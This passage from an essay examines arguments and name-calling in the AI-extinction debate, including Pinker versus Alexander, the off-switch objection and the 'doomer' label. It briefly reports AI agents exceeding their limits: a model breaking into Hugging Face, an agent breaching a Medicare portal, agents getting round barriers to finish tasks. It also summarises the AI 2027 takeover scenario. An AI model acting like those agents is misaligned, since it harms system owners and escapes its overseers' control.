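Ball is more convincing about experts who make claims outside their own field. He mentions Demis Hassabis's forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which astonishes drug developers, and Geoffrey Hinton's claims about consciousness, which exasperate cognitive scientists. He also notes that when CNN asked Coxon how AI would cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball says he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge.

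Marcus argues that Coxon, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what people there think but has no special knowledge of how a war between humans and machines would go. Marcus rejects Coxon's extinction scenario, but he also defended Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee or a Democratic operative. Those insults were either false or unsupported, and they would not have been evidence about AI even if true.

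In a later article, Ball argues that the answer to the warnings lies in how people frame them, not in numbers or probabilities. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men who make things the rest of us can't understand. That myth may explain why reporters asked Coxon so few hard questions. But if an AI system did become uncontrollable, describing it more modestly would not make it less dangerous.

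### Talking moonshine

People who warn about AI like to cite Ernest Rutherford as an expert who was wrong about his own field. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, said that anyone who expected a source of power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell (2014) used the story in an essay about AI, *Of myths and moonshine*, and Dafoe and Russell used it in their 2016 reply to Etzioni.

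Rutherford had a good reason for his opinion. As UnHerd explains, he was thinking of firing protons at lithium, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiment used far more energy than it released. Suppose, for illustration, that each hit releases 100 times the energy of one proton, but only one proton in a million hits. The experimenter gets back one ten-thousandth of the energy put in, and would get back only a tenth even if a thousand times as many protons hit. Szilard's chain reaction would keep itself going, so nobody would have to fire a new particle for every hit. Rutherford was right about the method he knew but assumed there was no other.

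Some reassurance about AI has the same weakness. LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end. Even if he is right, someone may find a better method, and LeCun's own company is looking for one.

The story is less helpful to someone who has to decide whom to believe before the outcome is known. In the 1930s Frederick Soddy, another eminent scientist, disagreed with Rutherford about atomic energy, so readers could not have settled the matter by trusting the experts. Nor could they have settled it by dismissing whatever sounded like science fiction, since H. G. Wells had put an atomic bomb in a novel.

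Physicists also had atomic fears that proved groundless. *Don't Worry* describes an old idea that a nuclear chain reaction might spread and blow up the world. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, seriously considered a version of this, that a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation and found that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely.

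Rutherford's mistake is therefore a good reason to examine a warning that experts dismiss, but not a reason to believe it. The physicists could do their calculation because they knew how much energy the reactions would release and how quickly it would escape. AI researchers have no such calculation for a superintelligent machine.

### Can people just switch it off?

Builders who call the warnings naive about engineering often mention the off switch. Russell writes that "we can always just switch it off" may be the most common response he gets from AI researchers. He compares it to saying that you can beat AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, by putting your stones on the right squares. Both are easy to describe but hard to do against an opponent that has planned for them.

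The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial test of these charges. Ball cites Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the operators could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention".

They weren't paying enough attention, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before they did. The incident therefore counts against anyone who describes today's agents as unstoppable, and against builders who assume they would notice in time. It can't show what would happen with a system clever enough to prevent people from switching it off.

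In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) uses an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal to argue that the real danger from AI is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". The breach is good evidence of ordinary security failures, but showing that fear of superintelligence causes them would require evidence that companies without that fear secure similar agents better.

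### Pinker and Alexander

The fullest recent argument about who is being naive was between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, neither of whom builds AI. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had long called the fear of extinction misguided. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, who had helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, challenged him to a public debate.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined Alexander's proposal for a debate, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He thought they reduced a complex question to two sides and rewarded clever insults. He apologised for any offence but repeated that most of the disaster scenarios were "preposterous". In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that debates were a bad way to find the truth. He said he had proposed one because challenging Pinker to a duel was illegal, and he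 called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

Apart from the insults, Pinker and Alexander disagree about what intelligence is. Pinker objects to treating it as a quantity of power that increases from animals to humans to all-knowing machines. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level.

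Alexander also looked up Pinker's past forecasts. In 2022 GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then added one. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that larger versions would keep making such mistakes, but GPT-4 got the sum right. In 2023 Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would "improve exponentially". These forecasts are a fair test of who was naive about the technology, and Pinker did badly on it.

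Some of Alexander's other evidence is weaker. He points out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, that researchers have found a similar pattern in animals, and that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets. But AI models' skills could improve together because newer models use more computing power, even if intelligence is not a single thing. Taller children likewise know more words than shorter ones because height and vocabulary both increase with age.

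Alexander's conclusion doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. Russell had made this point against Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" was meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that their survival still depends on us.

Pinker's remark about observation has held up better than his forecasts. A machine can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but it can't learn how a new pathogen would spread that way. Experiments take time, and other people may notice them. The writer Hanania, who discussed these questions with Pinker by email, had argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Both points are reasons to expect a slower and more visible danger, but weaker reasons to expect no danger, because humans also had to experiment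 before they could build nuclear weapons.

They also disagree about motives. Pinker had written years earlier that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto it. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces an interview with him by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. Instrumental convergence is the usual answer, and some readers of Pinker's earlier debates complained that he seemed not to know it. He could easily disprove that charge by stating the argument and saying where it fails. The agents that broke rules in 2026 give the argument some support. Nobody had built ambition into them, and they still got around barriers to finish their tasks, though none tried to take over the world.

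Pinker had also argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" would deal with serious risks. Russell replied that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out what could fail and preventing it. If flying is safe because engineers worry about crashes, its safety is no reason for them to stop. But a good safety record does show that worried engineers can succeed, which people who are certain of disaster tend to forget.

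### Pinker's November reply

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 23 November 2026) begins with a passage from *AI 2027*. In it, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, decides in mid-2030 that humans are in the way, and releases a dozen biological weapons. Drones then kill the survivors. Pinker headed this section "Really? Really?", the question Alexander had wanted to ask after every sentence of Pinker's own work.

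Pinker noted that 2027 was only six weeks away and that the forecasters had called it their most likely year, though he acknowledged that their median dates were later. But the passage he quotes puts the killings in 2030, and the most likely single year can still be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% each to 2028 and 2029, and less to every later year. 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then.

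He is right that the story is improbable, as any story with so many details must be. But Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three, also covers every other way that could happen. Someone could give this story one chance in a thousand and still expect a catastrophe. Vivid details can also make a story feel more likely than it is.

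According to Robbins's satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), which awards points in Rand's voice, Pinker also calls Alexander's estimates "moods with decimal points" in his reply. Ball had similarly complained that Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

We can test a forecaster's probabilities by checking whether events given a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time. Nobody can run this test on human extinction, so it would be foolish to attach any importance to the difference between 25% and 30%. But that is no reason to prefer a low number. Pinker's "preposterous" is also an estimate, and he has no better record of extinctions to base it on than people who give higher numbers.

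Pinker is also reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that humans supply. Alexander expects people to hand that work over to AI. Pinker has the stronger argument for now, because a system that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. The protection lasts only as long as AI needs human workers, and in *AI 2027* the machine waits to act until it no longer needs them. Researchers could track this dependence by measuring how much of the work of making chips and running power stations still needs people.

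They disagree most bitterly over whether AI can suffer. Alexander cites a "pain vector", a pattern inside a model that corresponds to pain, and compares doubters with surgeons who once operated on babies without anaesthetic. Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". Researchers can test whether such a pattern affects what a model does, but it is much harder to show that the model feels anything. Neither answer would settle whether AI is likely to kill people, since a machine could be dangerous without feeling pain.

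Pinker says he attacks ideas, not people. Calling an idea "preposterous" fits that rule, but his earlier writing sometimes broke it. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called discussions of AI's threat to humanity "unmoored" from biology, psychology and "real AI", and said the people who held them shared "a bad epistemic habit". Alexander had devoted a whole section of his letter to Pinker's honour.

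Robbins points out how much the two agree on. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Anyone who saw only the words "preposterous" and "dishonorable" would probably guess that they disagreed much more.

### Real harms without extinction

Marcus makes some of the same criticisms as Pinker, but is much harsher about the companies. He thinks AI is already causing harm and could cause much more, but that the idea that it will kill everyone is a fantasy. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt he has seen to explain how extinction would happen, but finds that explanation unconvincing. He accuses people who warn of extinction of underestimating humanity and knowing nothing about war.

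This criticism is more useful than calling them paranoid, because it identifies a step in the argument that other people can examine. Soldiers, biologists and engineers could say how a hostile machine might fail at each stage. But a missing explanation is not strong evidence of safety, since a beginner can be confident of losing to AlphaGo without knowing which moves will do it. The analogy is limited because the beginner can look at AlphaGo's past games, while there is no record of a machine fighting a war against humanity.

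Marcus also thinks that people who warn about AI are naive about their own influence. He writes that every time they say AI will kill us all, venture capitalists invest billions more. There is little evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom, and even if Marcus is right that they backfired, they could still be true.

Marcus agrees with Coxon's accusation that the companies are guilty of hubris. The factual part of this accusation is easy to check for some builders. Anthropic continues to build more capable models although Hubinger and others there believe that AI could kill everyone, and the people who would die have not agreed to that risk.

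Someone who fires a gun at a crowd, believing it to be loaded, is reckless even if it turns out to be empty. Likewise, people who build AI believing it to be dangerous could be reckless even if it turns out to be harmless, so the charge of recklessness can't be evidence that AI is dangerous. The charge also doesn't apply to LeCun, who builds AI but does not think it is dangerous. Builders who do see a danger would answer that stopping is also risky, because a less careful rival might go ahead without them. Whether that justifies continuing depends on moral judgments as well as facts.

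### Climate denial and religion

Russell wrote in 2019 that AI researchers had put much of their effort into "various forms of denial". He had come across the arguments that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, and that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. He also criticised a report by a group of prominent AI researchers for saying, without offering evidence, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. He suspected that researchers were acting out of tribalism, defending their field against what they took to be an attack.

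Russell was right to reject these bad arguments, but that does not refute the best arguments for the same view. His guess about tribalism, like David Krueger's about the culture of the field, can't show that the doubters are wrong. Russell's article ends by asking for less "tribal name-calling", but the book it comes from has a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) took that title to mean that the well-known researchers quoted there should be embarrassed.

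The word "denial" also suggests a comparison with climate change. Dafoe and Russell used climate change fairly, to show that a distant danger can deserve attention now. It would be unfair to equate everyone who doubts that AI will cause extinction with climate deniers, because climate scientists have measured the warming and largely agree on its cause, while AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of extinction. The comparison would better suit someone who still denied that AI was improving quickly or that agents had broken into other people's systems, since both are documented.

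Doubters prefer to compare the warnings with religion. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026), a software engineer, calls Yudkowsky a prophet with apostles. He accuses the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and tries to reason more clearly, of producing "salvation stories", abusive experiments and race science. He argues that this history matters now that former members are asking the public to trust them about AI.

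If Duncan's account is accurate, it is a reason to check what these people say before relying on it, but not a reason to think that AI is safe. Similarly, the fact that many religions have stories about a great flood is no reason to think that floods don't happen.

A better test of whether a belief resembles a religious faith is whether its holders say what would change their minds, and then change them. Several of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues did both. The charge is fairer against anyone who predicts doom but refuses to give a date, because a prediction with no date can never be proved wrong.

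### Doomers and accelerationists

"Doomer" is mostly an insult. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies AI safety researchers around San Francisco, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard one of them call themselves that. Brian Green, director of technology ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, called the word "a group signifier", because it shows which side the speaker is on.

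The label also hides large differences of opinion. People apply it both to Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks extinction is likely, and to Alexander, who gave his estimate of one in three in a post explaining why he was less of a doomer than some others.

Effective accelerationists, often known online as e/accs, chose their own name. They want people to build AI as quickly as possible. According to Kaplan, they believe that even AI wiping out humanity would be good, because intelligence would advance in the universe. An engineer who wants faster progress to cure diseases may not believe this at all, so "accelerationist" can be as misleading as "doomer".

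Some critics describe who the people worried about AI are instead of what they think. TechTarget quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who leads a technology non-profit, as saying that these people tend to be white, male and wealthy. A survey could check this. If true, it might help explain why they pay less attention to discrimination, but it would not change the chance that an AI system escapes control.

### What does name-calling do?

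Very little direct evidence shows how these insults affect researchers or the public. Green thinks people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction waste time fighting each other when they could be working on the problems. Johnston counted posts attacking people who warn about AI, but the count doesn't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

Pinker has worried about a different effect, that talk of doom makes people give up. His 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. But gloomy people may simply agree with both statements, so the survey can't show that warnings make people passive. And the AI workers who signed the July letter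 were asking for action.

Insults attract an audience, which gives both sides a reason to keep insulting each other even if nobody learns anything. After Alexander challenged Pinker, so many podcasters, debating societies and influencers offered to host the event that Alexander apologised to him for the harassment.

To test whether insults also make people harder to persuade, researchers could give two groups of doubters the same argument about AI risk, but add a sentence to one group's version calling people who disagree naive. They would need far more participants than Field's small experiment had.
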